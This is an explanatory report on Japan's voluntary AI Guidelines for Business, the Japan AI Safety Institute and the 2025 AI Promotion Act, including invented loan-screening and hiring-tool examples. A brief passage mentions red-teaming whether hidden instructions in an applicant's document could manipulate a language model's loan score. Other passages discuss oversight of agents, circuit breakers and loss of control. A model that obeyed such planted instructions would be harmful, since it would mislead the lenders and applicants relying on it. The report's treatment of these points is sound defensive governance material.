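# The Japan Research Institute on Japan's voluntary AI rules and the AI Promotion Act

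## What is the Japan Research Institute, and what has it published on Japan's AI rules?

The Japan Research Institute, Limited (JRI) is a Japanese research, consulting and IT company. It belongs to SMBC Group, which includes Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, one of Japan's largest banks. Its Japanese name is 日本総合研究所, usually shortened to 日本総研. The Nomura Research Institute and the Daiwa Institute of Research have similar names but are separate companies.

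Japan's domestic AI rules are mostly voluntary. Their core is the AI Guidelines for Business, non-binding guidance first issued in April 2024 by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), founded in February 2024, gives the government technical support and is not a regulator, as its deputy director Hiramoto (平本) explained in *AI規制について* (2024). The AI Promotion Act, a statute, took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The Act contains no penalties, but that is likely to change, given the Nippon.com news report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (27 November 2026).

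### JRI's owner and units

SMBC Group's *The JRI Future Vol. 1* describes JRI simply as a member of the group, with think tank, consulting and IT solutions as its three main functions. *31.03 Japan Research Institute*, a page on an anonymous notes site, states that JRI became a wholly owned subsidiary in 2003, but this claim is less reliable.

Despite its name, much of the Japan Research Institute's (JRI) work is building and running software for a bank. JRI acts as the SMBC Group's technology company and supports the large financial systems of the group's members, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *AIネイティブ時代 金融はどう変わるのか* (2026), a sponsored article in the online edition of the magazine Nikkei Business. Yanagi, a JRI director, is also the group's chief technology officer. In June 2026 JRI signed a broad partnership with the electronics company NEC to create new financial services. With NEC's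 help, it is also testing a way of building software that uses AI at every stage, from defining requirements to release, while people review each stage's output.

Three parts of the company could write about AI. The most obvious is the Advanced Technology Lab, the SMBC Group's research and development unit for AI and other new technologies. The Lab follows trends in IT, tests promising technologies and applies them in the group's business, according to JRI's notice for its stand at the 2025 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (日本総研, 2025). It also publishes survey reports. Ikeda (池田, 2025), who works at the Lab, gave a talk at the same conference on the Lab's recent projects, some of them joint research with universities and specialist companies. Neither description of the Lab's work mentions regulation.

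JRI's economists are the second candidate. *31.03 Japan Research Institute* lists the series they publish in: *Research Eye* for quick comments on the news, *Research Focus* for longer explanations, *Viewpoints* for opinion columns, and the journal *JRI Review*. AI policy would fit under "IT and Innovation", one of the themes of their reports. The consultants are the third candidate, and the least is known about their part. SMBC Group says they and the think tank work towards a "convivial society" with the help of digital technology, which is too general to show an interest in AI rules.

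JRI's opinion on binding AI rules is best read with its position in a banking group in mind. The business guidelines address companies that develop, provide or use AI, and the SMBC Group does at least two of these. The group's banks also answer to the Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator, which published an AI discussion paper in March 2025. In *Legal Risk Management and Governance Framework for the Use of AI*, Fukuoka and Yamamoto (2025) describe that paper as a first set of discussion points on the sound use of AI in finance. They add that risk management has become a critical issue for financial institutions as more of them adopt the technology. Stricter AI rules would therefore cost JRI's owner money, and JRI would do part of the work of complying. JRI would also know better than most commentators which requirements a large company can carry out.

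### JRI's publications on AI rules

Searches for JRI's writing on Japan's AI rules found no institutional report, signed column or press comment that could be opened, so this section lists no publications. JRI may still have written on the subject, since the Lab has its own report page and the economists publish often. The views on Japan's rules below are those of the officials, lawyers and academics named beside them, not JRI's.

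If such texts are found, only a report or recommendation that JRI issues in its own name could count as the company's position. A *Viewpoints* column or a remark to a newspaper gives the opinion of the person who wrote or said it, and even a paper in *JRI Review* may give only its author's opinion.

### Soft law, hard law, agile governance and the risk-based approach

*Soft law* means guidelines and codes that state what is expected of a company but carry no legal penalty. Ogawa (小川, 2024), in *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, a working paper on what Japanese businesses and citizens think of AI regulation, describes the business guidelines as soft law. The government uses them to share basic principles, concrete examples and best practices. A company that ignores them breaks no law, though it may have to explain itself to customers or investors if something goes wrong.

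*Hard law* means binding statutes and regulations that an authority can enforce. Ogawa's example is the European Union's AI Act of May 2024, which bans certain AI systems and sets requirements for developing and operating those it classes as high-risk.

Japan's AI rules don't divide neatly into hard and soft law. The AI Promotion Act is a statute, but it has no penalties, so in practice it works much like soft law. Older statutes that apply to everyone, such as those on personal data and copyright, also bind companies that use AI. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) calls this combination "hybrid", which is more accurate than the common shorthand that Japan has chosen soft law.

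*Agile governance* means managing a technology in a repeated cycle of setting goals, acting, checking the results, and revising the rules. The alternative is to fix detailed rules in advance and leave them in place until a legislature changes them. *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, connects this idea with two other features of Japanese policy. The government supports AI use as much as existing law allows, and it brings many kinds of participants into the process. The agile approach is attractive because ministries can rewrite guidance far faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Its weak point is checking, because mistakes are corrected only if someone finds them, and under voluntary rules the companies that made the mistakes are often best placed to do so.

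Under a *risk-based approach*, the strictness of a measure matches the likelihood and severity of the harm it is meant to prevent. To test how far Japanese opinion supports this, Ogawa interviewed businesses about how they make decisions when developing or supplying AI systems, and studied citizens through group interviews and a social survey. Both groups broadly accepted that stricter rules should apply where risks are greater. This agreement is limited, because people who share the principle can still disagree about which uses are dangerous or who should decide.

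A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications illustrates how these terms relate. Under a risk-based approach, the bank checks this system more strictly than one that drafts meeting minutes, because wrongly refusing a loan can seriously harm an applicant. Under agile governance, the bank sets a limit for wrongful refusals, measures them, and changes the system or the limit based on the results. The checks could be voluntary or compulsory under either approach. They are soft law if they appear only in ministry guidance, and hard law if a statute requires them and a regulator can fine the bank for skipping them.

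The EU's act sorts AI systems by risk and is binding, but voluntary rules such as Japan's guidelines can also be based on risk. A risk-based approach is therefore not an argument for voluntary rules, although it is sometimes presented as one. The dispute over the two models is mostly about enforcement and how much detail a government should write down before it knows how a technology will develop.

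### Japanese AI policy before 2024

Japan began working on AI rules well before chatbots made them a popular subject. In 2016, when it chaired the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, it proposed draft guidelines for AI research and development at a meeting of communications ministers in Takamatsu. The University of Tokyo's *AIガバナンス協調への道筋* (東京大学未来ビジョン研究センター, 2023), a set of policy recommendations, traces later international discussion of AI governance to that draft. The discussion continued at subsequent G7 summits, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and other bodies later adopted AI principles.

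In Japan, MIC issued guidelines on developing AI in July 2017 and on using it in August 2019. In March 2019, the Cabinet Office published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which concern society as a whole. These dates come from *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Iino [飯野], 2024), a METI official's presentation on the business guidelines. Iino takes from the 2019 principles the idea that AI can bring society great benefits, but that its development and introduction need to be done properly because its effects are so large. Later Japanese policy repeatedly combines promotion and caution in this way.

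Principles of this kind are hard for companies to apply, because an engineer can't work out what to test from a commitment to fairness alone. METI tried to address this with its AI governance guidelines of 9 July 2021, which were also voluntary and were updated in January 2022. Izumi, the METI official who led the drafting, explained the reasoning at a Hitachi forum in October 2021, and Hitachi Hyoron's *社会イノベーション事業におけるAIのガバナンスと倫理* records the talk. Izumi noted that image recognition was already helping to develop self-driving cars and to read X-rays, but that training data can contain discriminatory bias that then shows up in the system's behaviour. The guidelines were meant to help companies put the principles into practice so that AI could spread.

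CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* attributes Japan's preference for innovation and soft law partly to the country's culture and social background. That may be right, but the dates in Iino's presentation suggest that culture is not needed to explain the early years, when almost everyone was writing soft law. The EU published ethics guidelines in April 2019, the OECD a recommendation in May 2019 and UNESCO another in November 2021. The White House followed with a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, and the US standards agency with a risk management framework in January 2023. These documents were all non-binding, and Japan began to look unusual only as others moved towards legislation. In March 2023 the University of Tokyo group reported that several major countries and regions were considering regulatory bills, and it urged governments to coordinate while leaving room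 for each country's circumstances.

Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, then made the question urgent. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Japanese government launched its AI Strategy Council on 11 May 2023. Fukuoka (福岡, 2025), in *AI新法を読み解く*, treats the council's launch as the start of the process that led to the 2025 law. Later that month the council produced a provisional paper on the issues. According to Iino's summary, the council argued that the government should promote the development, supply and use of AI but also put up "guardrails" against its risks, a term that left open whether these would be compulsory.

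Japan chaired the G7 again that year and used the position to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint effort on the most advanced AI systems. According to Yoshinaga, the process produced eleven guiding principles for a code of conduct for developers of such systems. The G7 announced the full policy framework in December 2023. That month, the EU's institutions reached provisional agreement on the AI Act, with its bans and its duties for high-risk systems. Japan had helped write an international code for developers but still had no AI statute of its own. METI and MIC then turned to a single set of voluntary guidelines for business.

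## How do the business guidelines and the AI Safety Institute work?

METI and MIC published version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024. According to NLI Research Institute (2024), a think tank, they revised and merged MIC's separate guidelines on developing and using AI and METI's governance guidelines. This gave companies one official document to read instead of three. In their summary of public comments on the draft (2024), the ministries counted 441 comments from 47 companies and organisations and 3,506 from individuals. Respondents included Google, SoftBank and the business federation Keidanren, as well as publishers, record companies, consumer advisers and a group of lawyers who fight online piracy.

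In the introduction to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (総務省・経済産業省, 2025), the main text of version 1.1, the ministries say they kept the text voluntary because Japan hopes AI will help offset its shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed rules of conduct could hold back innovation. The main text covers aims and principles, and a much longer annex gives examples of how to apply them. Companies don't have to do everything in the annex. Version 1.2 kept this structure.

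### Roles and principles

The ministries divide businesses, including public bodies, into three roles. A *developer* collects data and trains and tests an AI model. A *provider* builds the model into a product, system or business process and supplies it as a service. A *business user* uses that service in its work. Under the guidelines, businesses have responsibilities towards people who use AI privately or are affected by a company's AI, but those people have none themselves.

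One company can hold several roles. In an example from the annex to version 1.2 (総務省・経済産業省, 2026), a technology firm supplies a generative AI model, and a company in a corporate group uses the model to build an assistant for the group's staff. That company is the provider. JRI, which builds systems for the SMBC Group, would also be the provider in a similar project.

All three roles share ten principles. Each business pursues seven of them itself: human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. It works with the rest of society on the other three, which are education, fair competition and innovation. The guidelines describe concrete practices under each principle. Transparency, for example, includes keeping logs and telling people that AI is in use, though not necessarily disclosing source code. Accountability includes naming a person in charge and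 keeping records of where data came from and who made which decisions.

Many of these tasks apply only "within a reasonable range", and companies may take their own resources into account. Two banks could therefore do very different amounts of work and both say they follow the guidelines. The principles can also conflict. The ministries acknowledge that a developer may sacrifice privacy or fairness for accuracy, and they leave the company to weigh its business risks and its influence on society.

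Companies that work with the most advanced AI systems have twelve further items, which come from the Hiroshima AI Process. They include:

- testing before release, partly by *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- watching for misuse after release and sharing information about incidents;
- publishing what the system can and can't do;
- protecting it against outside attackers and insiders;
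- marking AI-generated content, for example with digital watermarks, where this is technically possible.

Some of the first eleven items suit only developers, so providers and business users follow them as far as they are relevant. The twelfth, on promoting responsible use, applies to everyone who handles such systems. The definition covers "the most advanced" systems, including the latest foundation models, but sets no threshold for computing power or capability, so a company near the boundary has to classify itself. Developers can also voluntarily report on their compliance with the Hiroshima code of conduct through a framework that the G7 agreed with the OECD's help and opened in February 2025.

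### The governance cycle

The ministries recommend the following cycle for putting the principles into practice. It is the most detailed official account of how agile governance works inside a company.

1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** The company considers the benefits and harms of the system over its whole life, public attitudes to it, and its own experience with AI.
2. **Set goals.** It decides whether to go ahead at all. If it does, it writes down what it wants to achieve, usually in an AI policy that fits its wider business aims.
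3. **Design the management system.** It works out which people, procedures and checks it needs to reach those goals.
4. **Operate.** It runs the system and explains its goals and practice to people outside the company.
5. **Evaluate.** It monitors whether the management system works, and improves it.
6. **Reassess.** When laws, technology or other outside conditions change, it repeats the risk analysis and revises the goals if necessary.

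In the last two steps, a company evaluates whether its staff are meeting a target and reassesses whether the target itself is out of date. A company that only evaluates may keep meeting a goal that no longer protects anyone.

The ministries make senior management responsible for all this and say managers should treat governance as an investment, not merely a cost. A footnote in version 1.1 adds that managers may be held accountable for poor oversight of AI. Although the voluntary guidelines create no liability themselves, they could therefore serve as evidence in a legal dispute of what a careful company would have done.

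### Illustration: a bank buys a loan-screening tool

This example is invented, but its tasks come from the guidelines. A software firm trains a model on old loan applications. A vendor builds the model into a screening tool and sells it to a bank, whose loan officers use its scores when they decide on applications.

| Role | Main tasks | If nobody does them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the software firm | Check the training data and model for unfair bias; record how it collected and labelled the data; explain the model's limits to the vendor | The vendor and the bank don't know what the model learned or where it is likely to fail |
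| Provider: the vendor | Check that the bank's conditions match those the developer had in mind; monitor results for bias; ask the developer to reconsider the model if necessary | A model that worked elsewhere may misjudge this bank's customers for months |
| Business user: the bank | Use the tool as intended; enter accurate data; tell applicants that AI helps to assess them; have a person make a reasoned decision and explain it on request | Applicants can't challenge a score they have never heard of, and mistakes remain |

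If the bank trains the model further on its own loan records, it also takes on developer tasks. Managers could easily miss this because they see the bank as only customising something it bought.

The cycle begins before the bank buys the tool, when it lists the risks. The version 1.2 annex describes a relevant case, in which social media users reported that a credit card company gave women lower limits than men with the same income. The financial authorities investigated, and the company could not explain how its algorithm worked. The bank therefore sets two goals: officers should disagree with no more than 5% of the tool's refusals, and men and women with similar finances should have similar refusal rates.

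Wrongful refusals are hard to count because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay. The bank therefore has experienced officers review a random 200 of the 2,000 applications that the tool recommends refusing each month. The officers don't see the scores, which guards against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Suppose the officers would have approved 14 of the 200. That is 7%, or about 140 applicants a month across all refusals, so the bank has missed its first goal. It can lower the cut-off score, send more cases to officers or ask the vendor for a correction. If interest rates then rise sharply, the old repayment data become a poor guide, and the bank has to return to the risk analysis.

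No one can fine the bank for ignoring the guidelines. The ministries warn instead that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate. That threat is weak here because a refused applicant rarely sees enough cases to notice a pattern. Existing law and supervision by the Financial Services Agency still apply. According to Fukuoka and Yamamoto, the agency's 2025 discussion paper names managing outside vendors as one of the main difficulties with AI. They list contract terms and management frameworks among the remedies. The bank's best protection is therefore a contract that obliges the vendor to hand over test results and documents, which the bank may otherwise have no way to get.

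### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document". Nagano (永野, 2025), a METI official, said the pace is about one or two updates a year, with no set frequency. Version 1.01, a minor update, came out in November 2024.

Version 1.1 followed on 28 March 2025. The ministries' slides on the update (2025) describe a new classification of risks. It groups technical risks by whether they arise during training and input, at output, or when someone has to deal with the consequences. Social risks cover ethics and law, the economy, the information environment and the natural environment. The annex links each risk to the relevant principles, so a company can start from a problem it is worried about and find the matching advice.

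The same update expanded the advice on contracts and generative AI. It distinguished between buying a general AI service, having one customised and commissioning a new one, and referred companies to a contract checklist that METI had published in February 2025. The ministries noted that some companies hesitate to adopt AI because there is no clear standard for who is responsible when it causes an accident. They suggested sharing the risk by agreement and, in some cases, buying insurance. New case studies covered the IT company NTT DATA, the health start-up Ubie and the city of Kobe, partly because businesses had asked for smaller and more varied examples.

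Version 1.2 of the business guidelines appeared on 31 March 2026, and the law firm Kitahama Partners (2026) announced it to clients in its *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)*. The new version mainly added two definitions. An *AI agent* is an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. *Physical AI* takes in information through sensors, decides what to do and acts on the real world through motors or similar devices, as a warehouse robot does.

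A METI expert panel debated how much the draft should say about agents. The minutes of its February 2026 meeting record support for the draft's treatment of agents, but also a suggestion to leave definitions and specific risks for later years. In March, panel members found the security advice too general for systems that keep running without human involvement. They suggested naming measures such as *sandboxing*, which confines a program to a closed environment, and setting out how humans and agents divide responsibility.

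In their slides of 12 March 2026, the ministries added the risk of unintended actions and advised companies to give agents as few permissions as possible and to build in points where a person decides. They covered the related term "agentic AI" mostly in a footnote, pending a later update. They also clarified several questions about roles. For example, further training of a model is a developer's task, while connecting it to a company's documents is a provider's.

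Two smaller changes matter for the loan example. The ministries moved "discriminatory output" from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, because whether an output is discriminatory depends on more than a system's technical properties. They also proposed a warning that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are plausible text and do not show how it reached the decision. A bank that gave a refused applicant such reasons would not have explained the refusal.

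The guidelines' length had become a problem. In the version 1.2 annex, the advice for business users starts on page 175. To help beginners, METI prepared a handbook and MIC prepared a simple chatbot that finds the relevant passages.

### The October 2026 review

MIC's expert panel began work on the next version on 30 October 2026, and the ministries aim to publish it in late March 2027. According to *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版*, an article on the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), the secretariat described its own advice on agents in version 1.2 as basic and poorly organised, because the ministries had added it piece by piece to passages about older kinds of AI.

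The secretariat now proposes a table of measures for agents that gives each role its own task. Its six parts cover permissions, control of autonomous action, the soundness of what an agent learns and remembers, links with other services and agents, safety, and preventing overreliance. To limit permissions, for example, the developer restricts the data a model can consult, the provider restricts the tools it can use, and the business user regularly checks that it has stayed within these limits. To stop a malfunctioning agent, the developer builds in a "circuit breaker", the provider monitors the whole service, and the business user prepares a shutdown procedure.

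For robots and other physical AI, the proposals include emergency stop buttons, physical limits on movement, trials in simulation, and safety devices that work independently of the software so that a software fault can't disable them. The panel is still discussing these proposals and has not settled the wording.

Dividing the tasks improves on a general list of precautions, which each company could assume was meant for someone else. It also gives business users a lot of work, including checking logs, writing procedures and training staff. 日本時事新聞 doubts that small companies and local governments can manage this, and the secretariat itself asked members whether any item would be too difficult.

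Survey figures support that concern. In October and November 2025, 81% of respondents knew of the guidelines, up from 79% a year earlier, and 46% used them, up from 40%. The respondents were member companies of five associations, including the Japan Deep Learning Association. These companies probably pay more attention to AI than most, so use across the whole economy is likely lower. In October 2026, the ministries began a survey that also covers local governments and many more industry groups.

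Human checks may also become less effective as agents spread. According to a footnote in the version 1.2 annex, people alone may be unable to supervise AI systems that interact with each other at high speed, and one possibility may be to have AI systems monitor one another. Some of the October proposals, such as circuit breakers and independent safety devices, avoid this problem, but others still depend on a person to approve an action, read a log or start a shutdown.

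### The Japan AI Safety Institute

The government founded J-AISI on 14 February 2024, two months before version 1.0 came out. Britain and the United States had announced similar institutes in November 2023. Several ministries and agencies set up J-AISI together within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on digital skills and cybersecurity. The ministries say its job is to help develop safety standards and guidance, study ways to evaluate AI, collect technical findings and cases, and cooperate with its foreign counterparts.

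The business guidelines recommend testing but leave much of the method open. In September 2024 J-AISI published two guides that fill this gap. One sets out what to examine when evaluating an AI system's safety, and the other explains how to carry out red-teaming. The vendor in the loan example could use the evaluation guide to plan its checks. If the tool used a language model to read applicants' documents, the vendor could use the red-teaming guide to test whether hidden instructions in a document could raise a score.

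J-AISI has also mapped the business guidelines to another voluntary document, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This mapping, known as a crosswalk, matches items in one document with similar items in the other. A company that already follows the US framework can use the crosswalk to see which parts of the Japanese guidelines it has probably covered and where it has more to do. The crosswalk compares only the texts, so a match doesn't show that a company does what either document recommends.

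The institute, which studies how AI systems fail, can help decide what the next version of the guidelines recommends. It runs the secretariat for the revision jointly with MIC and METI, and the October proposals draw on its evaluation guide.

J-AISI cannot compel a company to do anything, because a Japanese public body needs a basis in statute to impose duties on private companies and J-AISI has none. Its tasks are research, guidance and cooperation. It cannot demand access to a model, order a test, delay a release or issue a fine. If a developer declines to have its model tested, J-AISI can only try to persuade it. J-AISI's guides are voluntary, like the business guidelines and the separate guidance the government adopted in December 2025 under the AI Promotion Act.

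Customers have more power in this respect. A bank can refuse to buy a screening tool unless the vendor signs a contract that binds it to follow the red-teaming guide. The government can do the same as a buyer. The Digital Agency, which oversees the government's own use of technology, told the October meeting that it would consider adding the revised advice on agents to its guidelines for government bodies, 日本時事新聞 reports. Those guidelines cover procurement, so advice that suppliers were free to ignore could become a condition of selling to the government.

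## What does the AI Promotion Act require, and what can the government do under it?

Most of the 28 articles in the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in May 2025, give tasks to the government itself. The Act contains no new regulations for large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In early 2024 Japan had seemed to be heading towards binding rules for the largest AI models. Two policy papers from that time recommended new regulations for large foundation models, according to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*.

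### Why Japan chose a promotion law

According to CSIS, changes abroad meant that strict AI rules would no longer have kept Japan in step with its allies. By the end of 2024, the United States had passed no AI legislation and had re-elected Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal the Biden administration's executive order on AI. In Europe, Mario Draghi's influential report on competitiveness reflected worries that the EU's AI rules had gone too far.

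The drafting papers suggest that foreign events were only part of the reason. A November 2024 Cabinet Office paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills, already described a law to promote the research, development and use of AI. The proposed law had parts on principles, basic measures, a national strategy and a headquarters, essentially the structure of the final Act. Trump won the election that month and took office in January, so officials had probably settled on a promotion law before they knew what his administration would do. They could still have prepared a separate bill on large models, but they didn't.

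The official reasoning comes from a study group that the government set up in July 2024 to consider whether Japan needed AI legislation. It heard 15 witnesses, including Google, Meta and the city of Kobe. JRI was not among them, but Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, which belongs to the same corporate group, appeared on 12 September 2024. This was months before there was a bill, so the bank's appearance does not show what either company thought of the law.

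In the interim report of 4 February 2025, the study group and its parent council recommended respecting companies' initiative and legislating only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. They gave several reasons:

- Penalties make rules easier to enforce, but legislators need time to define exactly what is forbidden.
- Japanese companies have a reputation for strict compliance, so a new regulation could make them hesitate more than necessary.
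- Existing laws already cover many of the harms that AI can cause.
- Other countries had used the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which models need extra rules, but developers were now building highly capable models that did not depend on scale.

The last reason weakened the case for regulating "large" models in particular, but not the case for regulating capable ones. The point about compliance rests on companies' concern for their reputation, which might also lead them to obey a duty that carries no penalty. The interim report relies on this, arguing that a statutory duty has some effect on companies even if nobody can punish them for ignoring it.

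The government also had figures to justify the bill. The Cabinet Office's summary put private AI investment in Japan in 2023 at about $0.7 billion, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, versus 46% in the United States and 56% in China. In another survey, 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. The investment and usage figures support promoting AI, but the survey on regulation supports stricter rules than the bill contained.

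The study group found that voluntary effort was not enough for one job, gathering information from companies in Japan and abroad. The government needed that information to follow how companies used AI and to investigate serious incidents, so the group wanted a statutory basis for asking them to cooperate. It also wanted the law to give a central body clear authority over AI policy across the ministries.

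Officials prepared an article-by-article explanation of the bill in January 2025, the month public consultation on the draft interim report closed. The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February, 24 days after the final report. The lower house passed it in April and the upper house on 28 May, according to IAPP's *Japan passes innovation-focused AI governance bill*. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the remaining chapters, on the Basic Plan and the headquarters, took effect on 1 September.

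White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* notes that the Act directly reflects most of the study group's recommendations. Fukuoka, a member of the group, called the bill important because it showed Japan's stance on AI legislation. That comment dates from April 2025, before the Diet passed the bill, so it concerns the bill's design, not its results.

### The main provisions

According to the official bilingual text, the Act's purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy by promoting AI in a coordinated way. Its principles include keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan, making the industry more competitive, and taking a leading role in international cooperation. Another principle is that the government must take measures such as ensuring transparency, because improper development or use of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright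 infringement.

The Act defines AI broadly, covering technology that performs the work of human cognition, inference or judgement and the information systems that use it. It sets no risk classes or size thresholds, so the same provisions apply to a simple sorting program and the most capable model on the market.

**Article 7** sets out the responsibilities of businesses that develop, supply or use AI, which would include both JRI and the group's bank. They are to try to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI. They also "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. This wording is stronger than for research institutes and citizens, who only have to *try* to cooperate. But the Act doesn't define cooperation, set a deadline for it or penalize refusal. One Asia Lawyers (2026), a law firm network, regards Article 7 as effectively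 the only provision addressed to companies.

Foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. The Act doesn't mention them, but debates in the Diet indicated that it should apply to them too, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The study group had argued that leaving them out would put Japanese companies at a disadvantage. It suggested contacting foreign companies through their Japanese branches or representatives, though those with neither would be harder to reach.

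Article 13 obliges the government to prepare guidelines that follow international norms, but it doesn't oblige companies to follow the guidelines. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with certain measures, and a lawyer could argue that the guidelines are among them. Even if that argument succeeded, a company that ignored the guidelines would face no penalty under the Act.

Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and considers countermeasures. Based on the results, it gives companies and others guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". That phrase is open-ended, but it doesn't authorise orders or fines. Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat someone worse for declining to follow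 it.

The study group wanted the government to act both when a serious problem occurred and when one was likely, but Article 16 refers only to cases in which an infringement has occurred. Its general mandate for research probably lets the government study near misses, but the text doesn't specifically require this.

**Articles 19 to 25** create the AI Strategy Headquarters, which drafts the Basic Plan and coordinates policy. The prime minister chairs it, with the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies and all other ministers as members. It can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can also ask anyone else for help, including private companies, when it particularly needs it. The headquarters therefore has more influence over the government than over the AI industry. That is still useful, because one AI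 system can involve the labour, health and communications ministries at once, and none of them can easily ignore a decision by the whole cabinet.

**Article 18** requires a Basic Plan that sets out the government's general policy and the measures it will take. The headquarters prepares a draft, the cabinet adopts it, and the prime minister publishes it. The plan directs ministries' work but creates no duties for companies.

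A supplementary article requires the government to review how the Act is working, taking account of international trends, and to make changes if necessary. It sets no date for this.

### Illustration: a complaint about a hiring tool

This example is invented. A software vendor sells a tool that scores recorded job interviews, and a retail chain uses the scores to reject applicants. A newspaper then reports that people with a regional accent get lower scores for the same answers.

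1. **The report reaches the government.** The Act has no complaints procedure and gives applicants no right to an investigation, so officials have to decide to take up the case. It also leaves open which agency does the work. The Cabinet Office, which runs the headquarters' administration, would probably involve the labour ministry.
2. **Officials investigate.** They ask the vendor for its test results and the retailer for its interview scores. Both companies must cooperate under Article 7. If the vendor refuses, however, the Act doesn't allow officials to search its offices, seize its records or fine it. They have to work with what the retailer and the applicants provide.
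3. **Officials give guidance or advice.** Suppose the retailer's data confirm the problem. Officials advise the vendor to correct the tool, and the retailer to have a person review the rejected applications.
4. **Officials inform the public.** If the vendor does nothing, they can warn other employers about the tool. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* includes "announcement" to businesses and citizens among the basic measures. The Act doesn't specifically mention naming a company, so officials would have to decide whether the warning required it.

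The Act doesn't let the government take any further action against the vendor. The government could propose a new law, but passing it would take time, and the law would normally apply only to later conduct. Publicity might work well in this case, because employers don't want a reputation for unfair hiring. It would have less effect on a vendor whose customers cared only about price.

The rejected applicants receive nothing under the Act. They could sue for damages under the Civil Code, but they would need evidence of how the tool had scored them, which the vendor and the retailer hold.

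The outcome is different if an older law also applies to the facts. Fujii, Tsunoda and colleagues (2024), lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, survey such laws in *AIのリスクと国内法令の適用関係*. The table adds one fact at a time to the example.

| Additional fact | Law that takes over | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor unlawfully used applicants' recordings to train the tool | Act on the Protection of Personal Information | The privacy regulator can order the vendor to stop, and disobeying the order is an offence |
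| The tool reproduces exercises from a publisher's interview guide without permission | Copyright Act | The publisher can ask a court to stop the copying and award damages |
| The vendor builds the tool into a robot, and a defect in the robot injures an applicant | Product Liability Act and any safety law that covers the robot | The applicant can claim compensation from the manufacturer, and a regulator may be able to order a recall |

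A complaint about training data can therefore lead to a binding order, while one about unfair scores may lead only to advice. The outcome depends on which older law applies and has little to do with how badly the tool has harmed people.

The study group considered this reliance on existing law normal. It wanted the ministries responsible for medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services to keep using their own statutes, and to consider new rules only if a risk appeared that those statutes could not handle. The interim report matches a long list of possible harms with the laws that apply to them. For discrimination in hiring, it lists labour law, the Civil Code, privacy law and statutes against particular kinds of discrimination, such as discrimination against disabled people. Discrimination based on accent doesn't fit neatly under any of those particular statutes. The report lists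 no existing law for the risk that people lose control of an artificial general intelligence. The Act lets the government study that risk and advise developers about it, but doesn't let it stop a developer.

### The December 2025 guidance and the two Basic Plans

The headquarters adopted its Article 13 guidance on the appropriate research, development and use of AI on 19 December 2025. The study group had suggested that the government might use such a document to ask developers to reduce inappropriate outputs, share information about their systems' risks and be suitably open about training data. Much of this overlaps with the business guidelines, but the new guidance has a higher status because it is based on a statute and comes from a body made up of the entire cabinet.

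Shigehara, of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, argued in March 2026 that companies should watch what each industry works out for itself, because the government's guidance leaves the specifics open (重原 (2026), in *AI 基本法とソフトローで日本の AI 活用は進むか*). In August that year, One Asia Lawyers warned companies that the lack of penalties did not mean they had nothing to do. In practice, the December guidance and the business guidelines set the standard of conduct that the Act leaves out.

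The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The draft was subtitled "Japan's revival through trustworthy AI" and had four areas of action: faster adoption of AI, stronger development, leadership in AI governance, and continuing change towards a society that uses AI. *AI関連制度整備の世界的潮流* (Tsuda and Fujii, 2026) lists the plan's three principles, which are that the government should combine innovation with managing risk, respond in an agile way, and treat domestic and foreign policy as one. The plan's overall aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

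Tanabe, an economist at the Daiwa Institute of Research, questioned in March 2026 whether Japan could achieve this. In *人工知能基本計画が目指す信頼できる AI*, Tanabe compared the plan's idea of trustworthy AI with the OECD's principles and found that the plan gives most weight to human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety. The United States and the EU have different priorities and methods, so Japan will have to align its criteria for evaluating AI with theirs if it wants to lead international rule-making. The plan also counts high-quality data in medicine, research and industry among Japan's strengths, but Tanabe found that progress in preparing and using such data varies between fields. This is a practical problem for the plan because a hospital, for example, can't train a useful model on records it hasn't yet organised.

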